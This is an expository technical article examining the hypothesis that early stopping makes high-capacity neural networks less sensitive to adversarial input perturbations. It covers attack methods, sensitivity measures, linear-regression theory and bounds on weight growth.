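# Early stopping and the sensitivity of high-capacity neural networks to small input changes

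## What the hypothesis claims and how sensitivity is measured

Early stopping means ending a neural network's training before the training loss has converged, usually by keeping the checkpoint (the saved weights) that does best on held-out data. Practitioners use it mainly to limit overfitting. Some researchers have suggested that the longer a large network trains, the easier it becomes to fool with tiny, deliberately chosen input changes, so stopping early would also make it less sensitive to them.

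An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the network's output as wrong as possible. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, mislabel a photograph by shifting each pixel by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. With larger shifts, a quarter of the pixel range, they raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier of handwritten digits to 99.9%.

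Whether an input change counts as "small" depends on the norm, which is the rule used to measure its size. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, and budgets in different norms cannot be compared directly. A 32×32 colour image consists of 3,072 numbers, so changing each by 0.01 gives an ℓ∞ size of 0.01 and an ℓ2 size of about 0.55. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) use the same conversion, multiplying the ℓ∞ budget by the square root of the number of input values to get the ℓ2 budget.

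High-capacity networks have enough parameters to fit their training set completely, including any wrong labels. Interpolation means fitting every training example exactly, and undertraining means stopping before the network has fitted all it could. Training starts from random weights, called the random initialisation, which already make the output depend on the input. This dependence is stronger for larger images.

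Standard training fits the weights to unaltered examples. Adversarial training perturbs the examples at each step so as to raise the loss, and fits the weights to the perturbed versions. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the second procedure as a problem with two nested parts:

min over weights θ of the average of [ max over allowed perturbations δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

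Here L is the loss, x the input and y its correct label. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. Mądry and colleagues also found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify unaltered images, so high capacity alone cannot explain the sensitivity. The hypothesis concerns what standard training does with that capacity and at what stage of training it does so.

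### Attacks

Nobody can try every perturbation within a budget. To measure robustness, researchers attack the network and count the answers that survive. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one step:

x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇ₓL) )

The attacker computes how the loss changes with each pixel, moves every pixel a distance α in the direction that raises the loss, and then applies Π, which moves the image back inside the budget if it has left it. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that PGD finds about as high a loss as any gradient-based attack can.

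A failed attack proves little because a better one might have succeeded. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure. The worst case is gradient masking, in which a network appears robust because its gradients are useless to the attack, even though harmful perturbations exist. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes networks trained against a one-step attack that were more robust when the attacker could read their gradients than when the attacker could not. This is a sign of masking, since extra information should never make an attacker weaker. For this reason, many evaluations now add AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, one of which uses no gradients.

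### Three measures

The first measure is the input gradient, the rate at which the network's output or loss changes as the input changes. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that when an attack's budget ε is small, the worst perturbation raises the loss by about ε times the size of the loss gradient. That size is the gradient's ℓ2 norm for an ℓ2 attack and the sum of the absolute values of its entries for an ℓ∞ attack. The input gradient is the slope at one point, and the Lipschitz constant is its worst case over the whole input space, defined as the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs.

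Decision distance is the size of the smallest change to an input that alters its predicted class. Clean accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with no perturbation. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under the strongest perturbation found within the budget ε. If the attack were perfect, robust accuracy would equal the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and whose decision distance exceeds ε.

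A two-pixel example shows that the gradient of a classifier's score can grow while the decision distance stays the same. A linear classifier with weights w = (3, 4) answers "yes" when the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ is positive. For the input (1, 0.5), the score is 3 + 2 = 5. The score's gradient is w itself, whose ℓ2 length is 5, so the shortest path to a score of zero has length 5/5 = 1 and ends at (0.4, −0.3). Doubling the weights raises both the score and the gradient's length to 10, so the decision distance is still 1. The boundary does not move, and every input gets the same answer as before.

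The loss gradient behaves differently again. The table uses the standard logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−score)), for an input whose correct answer is "yes".

| Weights | Score | Gradient of the score (ℓ2) | Gradient of the loss (ℓ2) | Decision distance (ℓ2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | 5 | 0.033 | 1 |
| (6, 8) | 10 | 10 | 0.00045 | 1 |
| (120, 160) | 200 | 200 | about 3 × 10⁻⁸⁵ | 1 |

Going down the table, one gradient grows, which suggests that the classifier is becoming more sensitive, while the other shrinks, which suggests the opposite. The decision distance stays the same. The last row is also a small example of gradient masking. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds 10⁻⁸⁵ to zero, so PGD on this loss would not move the input, and a careless evaluator would report that the network is robust. Since long training tends to inflate scores, this error makes late checkpoints look more robust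 than they are, which is one reason people dispute their evaluation.

The decision distance also depends on the norm. Under ℓ∞ it is 5/7, about 0.71, for the same classifier, because the attacker can move both pixels at once, and the score falls by 3 + 4 = 7 points for each unit that both move.

In deep networks, the loss gradient tracks vulnerability to attack better than the toy example suggests, up to a point. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained many networks of one design on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, using different methods and strengths of regularisation. Average loss gradient and vulnerability rose together almost as if one were a function of the other. But the relation between the rise in loss and the fall in accuracy under attack changed between early and late training. This is a problem here because testing the hypothesis requires comparing networks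 at those two stages.

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) gives a starker example. It compares two adversarially trained networks whose loss curves under PGD look nearly identical, with areas under the curves that differ by about 14%. Their robust accuracies differ by almost 60 percentage points. Some of that gap must come from the different budgets, since the loss curves use ε = 0.1 and the accuracies use ε = 0.2. Still, anyone who looked only at the loss curves would have judged the two networks equally robust.

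### Why undertrained networks are easy to flatter

A classifier that gives every image the same label has an input gradient of zero and an infinite decision distance, and no attack can change its output. On ten equally common classes, its clean and robust accuracy are both 10%, so its accuracy does not drop under attack. It is perfect by most measures of sensitivity, even though it is useless as a classifier.

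Real networks early in training can resemble it. In *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020) measure how little the direction of the input gradient changes when they add a little noise to the image. They intend this to measure robustness separately from accuracy. In one experiment, they trained a network on images whose only useful patterns were fragile ones. For roughly the first 25 epochs (passes through the training set), the network did no better than guessing, but its robustness score rose before its accuracy began to change. They interpret this as the network learning features that were robust but hardly useful. This kind of measure tends to give high scores to networks that have learned very little.

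The accuracy drop, clean accuracy minus robust accuracy, has the same defect in a milder form. Suppose one checkpoint has 60% clean and 30% robust accuracy, and a later one has 95% and 30%. The drop is 30 points for the first and 65 for the second, so the first counts as more robust by this measure. But their robust accuracy is the same, and the later checkpoint has much higher clean accuracy. There is no reason to prefer the earlier one unless a changed answer is worse than an answer that was wrong from the start.

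*Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) splits robust error into standard error (mistakes on unaltered inputs) and susceptibility (the further mistakes that the attack causes). The early checkpoint's 70% robust error is 40% standard error plus 30% susceptibility, and the late one's is 5% plus 65%. In the paper's experiments with few training examples, adversarial training lowered susceptibility but raised standard error by much more, so robust error was higher than under standard training.

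Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also distinguish the accuracy drop from vulnerability, which they define as the probability that some perturbation within the budget changes the predicted class. Vulnerability is never smaller than the drop because it also counts switches from one wrong class to another. The two measures are equal for a classifier that makes no mistakes on clean data, but they can differ for an undertrained classifier, which makes many mistakes.

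### The hypothesis in testable form

This suggests tracking robust accuracy. Let C(t) and R(t) be the clean and robust accuracy of a high-capacity network after t epochs of one standard training run, both measured on held-out data, with the same norm, budget and attack throughout. The hypothesis is that R peaks before C does. If the hypothesis holds, the checkpoint with the best clean accuracy has been trained too long for robustness, and stopping earlier would have made the network meaningfully more robust but somewhat less accurate on clean data.

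The weaker claim is that the accuracy drop, C − R, grows with training. The strong claim implies a version of this: if R peaks first, then C rises and R falls between the two peaks, so the drop is larger at the second. The weaker claim does not imply the strong one, because the drop can grow while R is still rising. If a run goes from 60% clean and 30% robust accuracy to 95% clean and 40% robust, the drop grows from 30 points to 55, but stopping early would lose 10 points of robust accuracy. Evidence that the drop or the input gradients grow is therefore not, by itself, evidence for stopping early.

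The budget ε must also be chosen carefully. If ε is close to zero, R and C are effectively the same curve and peak together. If ε is so large that every useful network fails completely, the constant classifier's 10% accuracy beats them all, and the hypothesis is trivially true. A fair test uses a budget at which at least one checkpoint scores well above chance.

Two related claims are easy to confuse with this one. The first concerns a different training procedure, adversarial training, where robust accuracy on test data falls late in the run. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) recommends early stopping for this procedure, and choosing the checkpoint with the best held-out robust accuracy has since become a default there, according to *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023). The second claim is that perturbations computed on an early-stopped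 network fool other networks more often. This makes the early-stopped network more useful to an attacker, but it does not show how well that network would itself resist attack.

### Where the idea came from

The hypothesis has no single identifiable origin. It appears in several forms, and people who hold one form do not always cite the others.

Overfitting was among the first explanations for adversarial examples, but Goodfellow and colleagues rejected it in 2014. They blamed the near-linear behaviour of networks, and reported that generic regularisers such as dropout (switching off random units during training) gave no significant protection. In the same paper, though, they used the error on perturbed validation examples to decide when to stop an adversarial training run, because the error on clean ones had levelled off. *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2018) returned to overfitting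 and compared digit classifiers after different numbers of epochs. The digit 8 was the easiest to attack after one epoch, but 2, 4 and 5 were the easiest after thirty.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues gave the plainest early statement of the hypothesis in 2019, when they wrote that "early stopping effectively acts as a defense". They enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 256×256 pixels and tracked test performance during training. The clean error rate fell throughout. With little or no adversarial regularisation, the test loss began to rise after about 50 epochs, and the error rate under attack followed a very similar curve. This result matches the testable form of the hypothesis, but it comes from a single dataset of artificially enlarged images, and the attack budget was 0.08% of the pixel range, which is very small even for this field.

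Another version of the hypothesis is stated in terms of features. Wang and Horne (2020), in *Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement*, reported that at a certain stage of training networks begin to rely heavily on "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Benz and colleagues said that networks learn robust features first and non-robust ones later, and used this order to explain why early-stopped networks produce perturbations that transfer well. *Going Further* (2023) tested that explanation and found that early stopping helped transfer about equally whether the network had trained on robust or non-robust features. This result counts more against the explanation of transfer than against the hypothesis itself.

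*On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* (2022) gives one theoretical version of the hypothesis. For one kind of fully trained two-layer network with very many inputs, it derives that normalised test error and normalised sensitivity add up to one, so any fall in error comes with an equal rise in sensitivity. However, the error falls in that result because the network has more hidden units, not because it trains for longer.

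Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, deal with training time directly. They study networks that classify the nodes of a graph, and prove an upper limit on the damage an attack can do. Each layer contributes a factor of

2^t · ‖W₀‖ + 2^(t+1) · ‖W*‖

where t is the number of epochs, W₀ the layer's initial weights and W* the weights towards which training converges. The limit grows with t, and Ennadir and colleagues conclude that more epochs mean more vulnerability. The proof does not establish that much. An upper limit can rise while the thing it limits stays put, and this one goes to infinity even as the weights, by the paper's own assumption, settle at W*. Their experiments carry more weight than the theorem here: they report that a balance point between clean accuracy and robustness does exist along the training run.

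*Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (2026), the most recent related paper, finds that the shallow layers of an image classifier are most stable early in training and that standard training does not preserve this stability. The disturbances it studies are image corruptions, such as those caused by noise or bad weather. These are not designed to fool a particular network, and a network can withstand them and still fail against a far smaller adversarial perturbation.

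## Early stopping as weight shrinkage: the linear case worked out

In linear regression, the weights at every moment of training have an exact formula, so we can calculate what stopping early gains or loses. Scetbon and Dohmatob (2023) did this for adversarial perturbations in *Robust Linear Regression* and found that the answer depends on the norm of the attack. Some stopping time always gives nearly the best robustness any linear predictor can have against Euclidean (ℓ2) attacks, but every stopping time can give poor robustness against other attacks.

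Each input x in their setting is a list of d numbers, its features, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. If the features are uncorrelated, Σ is diagonal and its entries are the features' variances. The correct output is x·w\*, a weighted sum with target weights w\*, and the model predicts x·w. Training starts from w = 0 and lowers the squared error by gradient descent. The supply of training data is unlimited, so noise in the labels averages out. With very small steps, gradient descent becomes a continuous process, gradient flow, and the weights at time t (the number of steps times the step size) are

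w(t) = (I − exp(−tΣ)) w\*

If the features are uncorrelated, the weight on a feature with variance s reaches a fraction 1 − e^(−ts) of its target by time t. For a feature with variance 1, the weight reaches 95% of its target by t = 3. For a feature with variance 0.01, it reaches only 3% by then and doesn't reach 95% until t = 300. If the features are correlated, the same holds along the principal directions of the data.

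Stopping early therefore leaves every weight short of its target, and the weights on low-variance features fall shortest. An attacker can also exploit these features with the smallest input changes. A shift of 0.3 is within the ordinary variation of a feature with a standard deviation of 1, but it is three standard deviations for a feature with a standard deviation of 0.1.

### What an attack adds to the error

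Suppose the attacker may shift x by any δ of length at most ε. (Scetbon and Dohmatob write r for this budget.) The prediction then changes by δ·w, which is at most ε‖w‖, and the attacker reaches that maximum by pushing along w. Since the attacker can push either way, they choose the direction that makes the existing error worse. If the error on the unaltered input is e, the worst squared error is (|e| + ε‖w‖)². Averaging this over Gaussian inputs gives the adversarial risk:

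adversarial risk = E + ε²‖w‖² + 2√(2/π) · ε‖w‖ · √E

The first term, E = (w − w\*)ᵀΣ(w − w\*), is the clean error, the average squared error on unaltered inputs. The second is the error an attacker could cause in a predictor that made none of its own. The third comes from the attacker adding to existing errors. Its factor √(2/π), about 0.80, is the average absolute value of a standard Gaussian variable.

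Training pulls these terms in opposite directions. It lowers E towards zero and raises ‖w‖ from zero to ‖w\*‖.

### A two-feature example

This example has two uncorrelated features with variances 1 and 0.01, target weights w\* = (1, 5) and a budget of ε = 0.3. The second feature hardly varies but has a large weight, so it contributes a fifth of the output's variance (0.25 out of 1.25).

| Time t | Weights | Clean error | Adversarial risk |
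|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | (0.63, 0.05) | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| 2 | (0.86, 0.10) | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| 3 | (0.95, 0.15) | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| 10 | (1.00, 0.48) | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 100 | (1.00, 3.16) | 0.03 | 1.31 |
| convergence | (1, 5) | 0 | 2.34 |

At t = 3, the three terms of the risk are 0.238, 0.083 and 0.225. At convergence only the second term is left, and the weight of 5 on the low-variance feature contributes 2.25 of its 2.34. By t = 100, the predictor under attack does worse than one that always outputs zero.

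As the hypothesis predicts, the clean error falls throughout training, while the adversarial risk is lowest near t = 2. The exact stopping time matters little here, since any time between t = 2 and t = 10 gives an adversarial risk within 0.02 of the minimum. Stopping early leaves a clean error of about 0.24, roughly a fifth of the zero predictor's.

### Why some stopping time is always nearly optimal

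The guarantee for Euclidean attacks depends on a comparison with ridge regression, the linear counterpart of weight decay. Ridge regression keeps the weights small by adding a penalty λ‖w‖² to the squared error. With unlimited data, it shrinks the weight on a feature of variance s to s/(s + λ) times its target value.

Xing, Zhang and Cheng (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression*, proved that the linear predictor with the lowest adversarial risk under a Euclidean attack is always a ridge solution. The best penalty depends on the attack budget, on Σ and on w\*. It is zero for budgets below one threshold and infinite for budgets above another. In the two-feature example, the thresholds are about 0.08 and 1.12. Early stopping therefore doesn't help against an attacker with a budget under 0.08, because the fully trained predictor is exactly optimal. If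 the budget is over 1.12, the best linear predictor has zero weights, so its output doesn't depend on the input.

For budgets between the thresholds, Scetbon and Dohmatob show that the best stopping time has an adversarial risk of at most 1.6862 times the optimum. Their proof pairs each stopping time t with the ridge penalty λ = 1/t and uses two inequalities, which hold for every x ≥ 0:

e^(−x) ≤ 1/(1 + x)

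1 − e^(−x) ≤ 1.2985 · x/(1 + x)

Let x = ts. The left side of the first inequality is the fraction of a target weight still missing at time t, and the right side is the fraction missing under ridge regression. The early-stopped predictor therefore has no more clean error than the ridge predictor paired with it. By the second inequality, its weights are at most 1.2985 times as large, so an attack on it does no more harm than an attack on the ridge predictor with a budget 1.2985 times as large. Multiplying the budget by c ≥ 1 multiplies the adversarial risk by at most c², and 1.2985² is 1.6862 up to rounding. Since one of the ridge predictors is optimal, stopping at the time paired with it gives an adversarial risk at most 1.6862 times the optimum.

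The factor is a worst case. In the two-feature example, the best ridge penalty is about 0.15 and gives an adversarial risk of 0.529, compared with 0.538 at the best stopping time, a difference of about 2%. If all features have the same variance, there is no gap, because the optimum is a scaled-down copy of w\* and gradient flow passes through it.

Both inequalities come from *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018), which uses them to study ordinary estimation error on finite, noisy data. It proves that the error of gradient flow at time t is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with penalty 1/t. When both methods use their best setting, the average error of gradient flow is at most 1.22 times that of ridge. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 features, the lowest errors of the two methods differed by less than half a percent.

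The pairing is only approximate, though. In the two-feature example, gradient flow separates the features more sharply than ridge regression does. At t = 3, gradient flow has given the weak feature 2.96% of its target weight, close to the 2.91% that ridge regression gives it with λ = 1/3. But the strong feature has reached 95% of its target weight under gradient flow, compared with 75% under ridge regression.

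The link between early stopping and ridge regression is much older than the study of adversarial examples. Ali and colleagues trace early stopping to a 1974 paper on ill-posed equations and name Friedman and Popescu (2004) among the first to make the link explicit. Wang, Zhou and Fu (2022), in *The Implicit Regularization of Momentum Gradient Descent with Early Stopping*, extend it to gradient descent with momentum, where each step carries over part of the previous one. They pair the time t = √(2/λ) with the penalty λ and prove a tighter factor of 1.54. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) extends the link to mirror descent, a family of methods that measure the size of a step differently and correspond to other penalties.

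### How bad full training can be

Scetbon and Dohmatob also prove that the fully trained predictor can be worse than the optimum by an arbitrarily large factor. Once the budget ε passes the lower threshold, the ratio of the predictor's risk to the optimal risk is at least ε²‖w\*‖² divided by the zero predictor's error, which grows without limit as ε grows.

That alone is weak support for early stopping. The bound comes from comparing full training with the zero predictor, and a large enough budget makes any useless predictor look good, as with the constant classifier. The two-feature example has a milder form of the same problem, since its budget of 0.3 allows a perceptible change, about 30% of the typical length of an input.

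A construction in the paper's appendix is more convincing. It has d features, whose variances fall off as a power of their rank, random target weights of similar size, and a budget of 1/√d. With 10,000 features whose variances are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the budget is 0.01, less than 1% of the typical length of an input. The average risk is then about 1.6 for the zero predictor, about 1 for the fully trained one, and about 0.03 for the one stopped at t = 10,000, which has a clean error of 0.006. As the number of features grows, the optimal risk goes to zero while the risk of full training stays near 1.

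Here the attack is tiny and stopping early loses almost no accuracy. The fully trained predictor is fragile because it has thousands of weights on features that barely vary. Each weight contributes almost nothing to the output, but together they make w long, and an attacker can change all the features at once so that the effect on the output scales with that length.

### Choosing the stopping time

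The guarantee applies to the best stopping time in hindsight. The proof uses a stopping time of one over the optimal ridge penalty, which depends on w\*, which training is supposed to find.

Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023) removed most of this difficulty in a second paper, also titled *Robust Linear Regression*. They show that choosing λ = ε² brings the adversarial risk within a constant factor of the optimum for any Σ and w\*. Together with the pairing t = 1/λ, this gives a stopping time of about t = 1/ε² for Euclidean attacks. For the two-feature example, this is t ≈ 11, with a risk of 0.56, within about 5% of the best possible. For the 10,000 features, it is t = 10,000, the time used above.

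Using the rule still requires knowing the budget, because the right stopping time depends on it. If the true budget in the two-feature example is 0.05, stopping at t = 11 leaves a clean error of about 0.20 in exchange for unneeded protection. Full training would have had an adversarial risk of 0.065.

### Attacks measured in other norms

If we measure attacks in a different norm, the risk formula keeps the same form, but ‖w‖ becomes the dual norm, which is the largest change in output that an attack of size 1 can cause. For an ℓ∞ attack, this is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The training path stays the same because gradient flow doesn't depend on the attack norm.

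Scetbon and Dohmatob show what can go wrong when two features have equal variance but an attacker can move one much further than the other. In one instance of their example, the target weights are (0.1, 1), and the attacker's budget allows a shift of 10 in the first feature or 0.1 in the second. The attacker can change the fully trained predictor's output by 0.1 × 10 = 1 through the first feature, but by only 0.1 through the second. The obvious defence is to ignore the first feature, which gives the predictor (0, 1), with a clean error of only 0.01 and an adversarial risk of about 0.036.

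Gradient flow never comes close to the adversarial risk of the predictor (0, 1). Since the variances are equal, both weights grow at the same relative rate, and w(t) is always a scaled-down copy of (0.1, 1). Stopping earlier therefore reduces the weight on the exposed feature only by reducing the useful weight in the same proportion. The lowest adversarial risk anywhere on the path is about 0.91, roughly 25 times that of (0, 1), and this ratio grows without limit as the example becomes more lopsided.

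The paper also gives a second construction that does not need the contrived norm. It uses ℓ∞ attacks, the usual kind in image research, and again has features of equal variance. A few target weights are large and the rest are small, and a good defence keeps only the large ones. The best point on the path is worse than this defence by a factor that grows without bound as the number of features increases.

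But that factor grows very slowly. With 150,528 features, the number of values in a 224×224 colour photograph, the best point on the path has only about twice the risk of the defence, according to the risk formula. At 3,072 features, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, dropping the small weights lowers the risk by only about 3%. Scetbon and Dohmatob also prove that scaling down w\* is close to optimal against ℓ∞ attacks when the features have equal variance and the target weights are all of similar size. So early stopping can fail when the norm is mismatched, but how much risk the mismatch adds depends on how unevenly the useful weights are spread.

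### A separate learning rate for each feature

Scetbon and Dohmatob fix this by changing the path the weights take during training. Their method, GD+, rescales the features before training and converts the weights back afterwards, which amounts to giving each feature its own learning rate. Features that the attacker can move easily get low rates, so the model learns them last.

In the lopsided example, the right rescaling makes the second weight grow 10,000 times as fast as the first. By t = 0.1 the weights are about (0.0001, 1), almost exactly the predictor that ignores the exposed feature, and the adversarial risk is again 0.036. The method restores the factor of 1.6862 for every attack norm whose budgets differ between directions but whose allowed shifts still form an ellipsoid.

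For ℓ∞ and the other ℓp norms, they prove that if the features are uncorrelated, some choice of learning rates brings the path within a factor of 1.1124 of the optimum. The proof does not give a practical way to find those rates, because it derives them from the optimal weights, and anyone who already has those weights has no need to train. In the experiment for this case, they first located the optimum by grid search. For general norms, they propose a different method without early stopping, which estimates w\* and Σ from the data and then minimises a close approximation of the adversarial risk directly.

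### What carries over from the linear case

In regression, shrinking all the weights limits how far an attack can move the output. That alone does not make a linear classifier more robust, because its decision boundary does not depend on the scale of the weights, as in the two-pixel example. If all features have equal variance, gradient flow changes only the scale of w, so stopping early at any time after zero does not change the classifier's predictions.

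Early stopping can help a linear classifier only by changing the proportions between the weights, as it does in the two-feature example. Suppose that each predictor classifies by the sign of its output and that the correct label is the sign of x·w\*. With ε = 0.3, the classifier has a clean accuracy of 86% and a robust accuracy of 71% at t = 3, 95% and 34% at t = 100, and 100% and 17% at convergence. The early classifier is more robust because it relies on the high-variance feature, not because its weights are small.

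Assuming unlimited data is also a strong assumption, since it rules out overfitting to noise. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026) drop this assumption in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*. They train very wide networks on n noisy examples of a smooth function, in the lazy regime, where the weights stay so close to their initial values that the network behaves as a linear model around them. If training stops at a suitable time, the adversarial risk falls as fast with n as any method can guarantee. When the network is instead trained until it interpolates the data, the risk grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of nε^d, where ε is the perturbation budget and d is the input dimension, so for a fixed ε, more data makes the interpolating network less robust.

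This result favours early stopping over interpolation, but it does not show that robustness requires stopping earlier than accuracy does. The stopping time in the theorem depends on the amount of data and the smoothness of the function, not on the budget, and the same stopping time gives the best guaranteed rate for clean error. In the paper's experiments, clean error also falls and then rises. Much of the benefit may therefore be the ordinary benefit of not fitting noise.

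In *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, Peng and Yang (2026) trained a neural network for up to 1,000 epochs on each of 100 random splits of the data into training and test sets, and measured the error under ℓ∞ attacks throughout training. The median error under attack reached its minimum considerably earlier than the median clean error. This agrees with the two-feature calculation and with the testable form of the hypothesis, although the task was regression, not classification.

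All the theorems about early stopping here also assume that the output starts at zero. Scetbon and Dohmatob start with zero weights. Hou and colleagues start with random weights, but they build the network from two identical halves and subtract one half's output from the other's, so the two outputs initially cancel, which doesn't happen in an ordinary network.

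## How weights and input gradients grow as a deep network trains

For a linear predictor under a Euclidean attack, the length of the weight vector determines how far the attacker can move the output. The Lipschitz constant plays a similar role in a deep network, since an attack with budget ε can move the output by at most ε times that constant. If the constant grows during training, late checkpoints may be more fragile than early ones. Computing it exactly is intractable for networks of realistic size, so researchers calculate upper and lower bounds instead.

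### Why the norms of the layers multiply

Each layer of a simple network multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a fixed bias and applies an activation function. The spectral norm ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Adding a bias does not change the difference between two inputs, and common activation functions never enlarge it. One example is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If two inputs differ by a length δ, the outputs of the first layer therefore differ by at most ‖W₁‖δ, those of the second by at most ‖W₂‖‖W₁‖δ, and so on through all T layers:

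Lipschitz constant ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_T‖

Small changes compound in this product. If the norm of every layer in a ten-layer network grows by 10%, the product grows by a factor of about 2.6.

The product can also far exceed the network's true Lipschitz constant. Suppose the first layer multiplies one coordinate by 10 and another by 0.1, and the second layer does the reverse. Each layer has norm 10, so the product is 100, but the layers cancel out and the true constant is 1. In *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, Khromov and Singh (2023) calculated the product for ResNet50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, on the ImageNet photograph collection. It was around 10²⁷ before training started. The gap between the product and the largest gradient they found at any sampled training image reached about 40 orders of magnitude. For transformers the product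 doesn't exist, because a standard attention layer has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs.

### Why weights grow after every answer is right

Most classifiers train on the cross-entropy loss, whose two-class form is the logistic loss from the two-pixel example. This loss falls as the score of the correct answer rises, but it never reaches zero. A network that already classifies every training example correctly can still lower its loss by enlarging its weights to make all its scores larger.

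The smallest example has one weight w, which starts at zero, and one input, equal to 1, whose correct answer is "yes". Under gradient flow, the weight at time t satisfies

w + e^w = t + 1

The answer is correct as soon as w is positive, but w keeps growing. It is 2.2 at t = 10, 4.6 at t = 100 and 6.9 at t = 1,000. Each further increase of about 2.3 takes ten times as much training as the one before.

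Unlike cross-entropy, squared error sets a target for each score and penalises overshooting. Yet Khromov and Singh found that sensitivity grew similarly under both losses, with only slightly lower values under squared error. This suggests that cross-entropy is not the only cause of the growth, because otherwise sensitivity should stop rising under squared error once the network fits its targets.

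Input gradients grow partly because the network has to fit the data. If two training images of different classes are a distance of 5 apart and their outputs must differ by 10, the output has to change at a rate of at least 2 somewhere between them. A newly initialised network with nearly constant outputs has a smaller slope than this, so training has to increase it.

### A bound that grows with the number of epochs

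Ennadir and colleagues combine the product of norms with an estimate of how far gradient descent can move the weights. They call a network (ε, γ)-robust if the largest output change that an attacker with budget ε can cause, averaged over inputs, is at most γ. Their Theorem 6 gives this value for a network with T layers after t epochs:

γ = ε · ∏ᵢ ( 2^t · ‖W₀⁽ⁱ⁾‖ + 2^(t+1) · ‖W\*⁽ⁱ⁾‖ )

The product runs over the layers. As before, W₀ stands for a layer's initial weights and W\* for those towards which training converges.

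The proof assumes that the loss is L-smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance the weights move. It also assumes a learning rate η of at most 1/L and counts each epoch as one step. The gradient is zero at W\*, so its size at any other W is at most L‖W − W\*‖. One step of gradient descent then gives

‖W_t‖ ≤ (1 + ηL) · ‖W_(t−1)‖ + ηL · ‖W\*‖

Since ηL is at most 1, each step at most doubles the norm and adds ‖W\*‖. Applying this bound t times gives the powers of two in the theorem.

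This calculation allows every step to push the weights directly away from zero with the largest possible gradient, although the theorem assumes that the weights are converging to W\*. Suppose two layers have initial and final norms of 1. At t = 10 the bound is (1,024 + 2,048)² · ε, or about 9.4 million times ε. If the weights have converged by then, the product of the actual norms is 1, and no attack can move the output by more than ε. Another ten epochs would multiply the bound by about a million, even though the network would stay the same.

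Ennadir and colleagues note that (1 + ηL)^t can replace 2^t, and that for a small learning rate η this is close to 1 + tηL, which grows only linearly. The approximation requires tηL to be small, which a small η alone doesn't guarantee. If ηL is 0.01 and training lasts 300 epochs, the length of their graph experiments, (1 + ηL)^t is about 20 and the linear approximation is 4. Like 2^t, (1 + ηL)^t also grows without limit while the weights settle.

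Another problem is that the proof assumes W\* exists. Once a network can fit its whole training set, cross-entropy without weight decay has no minimum at any finite weights, so the proof excludes the one mechanism that actually makes weights grow indefinitely.

Their Lemma 7 adds the assumption that the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some amount μ > 0 in every direction. Each layer then contributes

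(1 − μ/L)^t · ‖W₀‖ + 2‖W\*‖

The bound now approaches a value that depends only on the final weights. But it can fall while the quantity it limits rises. If two layers start with norm 0.1 and converge to norm 1, the bound falls from 4.41ε towards 4ε, while the product of the actual norms rises from 0.01 to 1.

Deep networks don't satisfy the assumption of strong convexity. A strongly convex function has exactly one minimum, but swapping two hidden units along with their connections gives a different set of weights with the same loss.

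### What happened on citation graphs

Ennadir and colleagues ran their main experiments on a two-layer graph convolutional network, which classifies each node of a graph from its own features and those of its neighbours. They used two citation networks, Cora and CiteSeer, in which nodes are papers and edges are citations. Cora has 2,708 papers, 5,208 edges and 7 classes, and CiteSeer has 3,327 papers, 4,552 edges and 6 classes. They repeated each experiment ten times.

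Their two main attacks, Mettack and a version of PGD for graphs, add or remove edges. The attack budgets ranged from 10% to 40% of the graph's edge count. At every epoch, they measured test accuracy with and without an attack. On both datasets, clean accuracy rose and levelled off, while attacked accuracy rose, peaked and then fell. They recommend stopping at the peak, where clean accuracy is already close to its final value.

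The hypothesis predicts this pattern. Its relevance to sensitivity to small input changes depends partly on when the attack happens. A test-time attack alters the input to a trained network, while a poisoning attack alters the data before training, so the network learns from the corrupted version. Mettack was designed for poisoning and searches for the edge changes that will do the most damage after a network has trained on the altered graph. PGD can be used for either type of attack. The paper defines robustness as if the attack came at test time, but it does not state when the attacks happen in its experiments.

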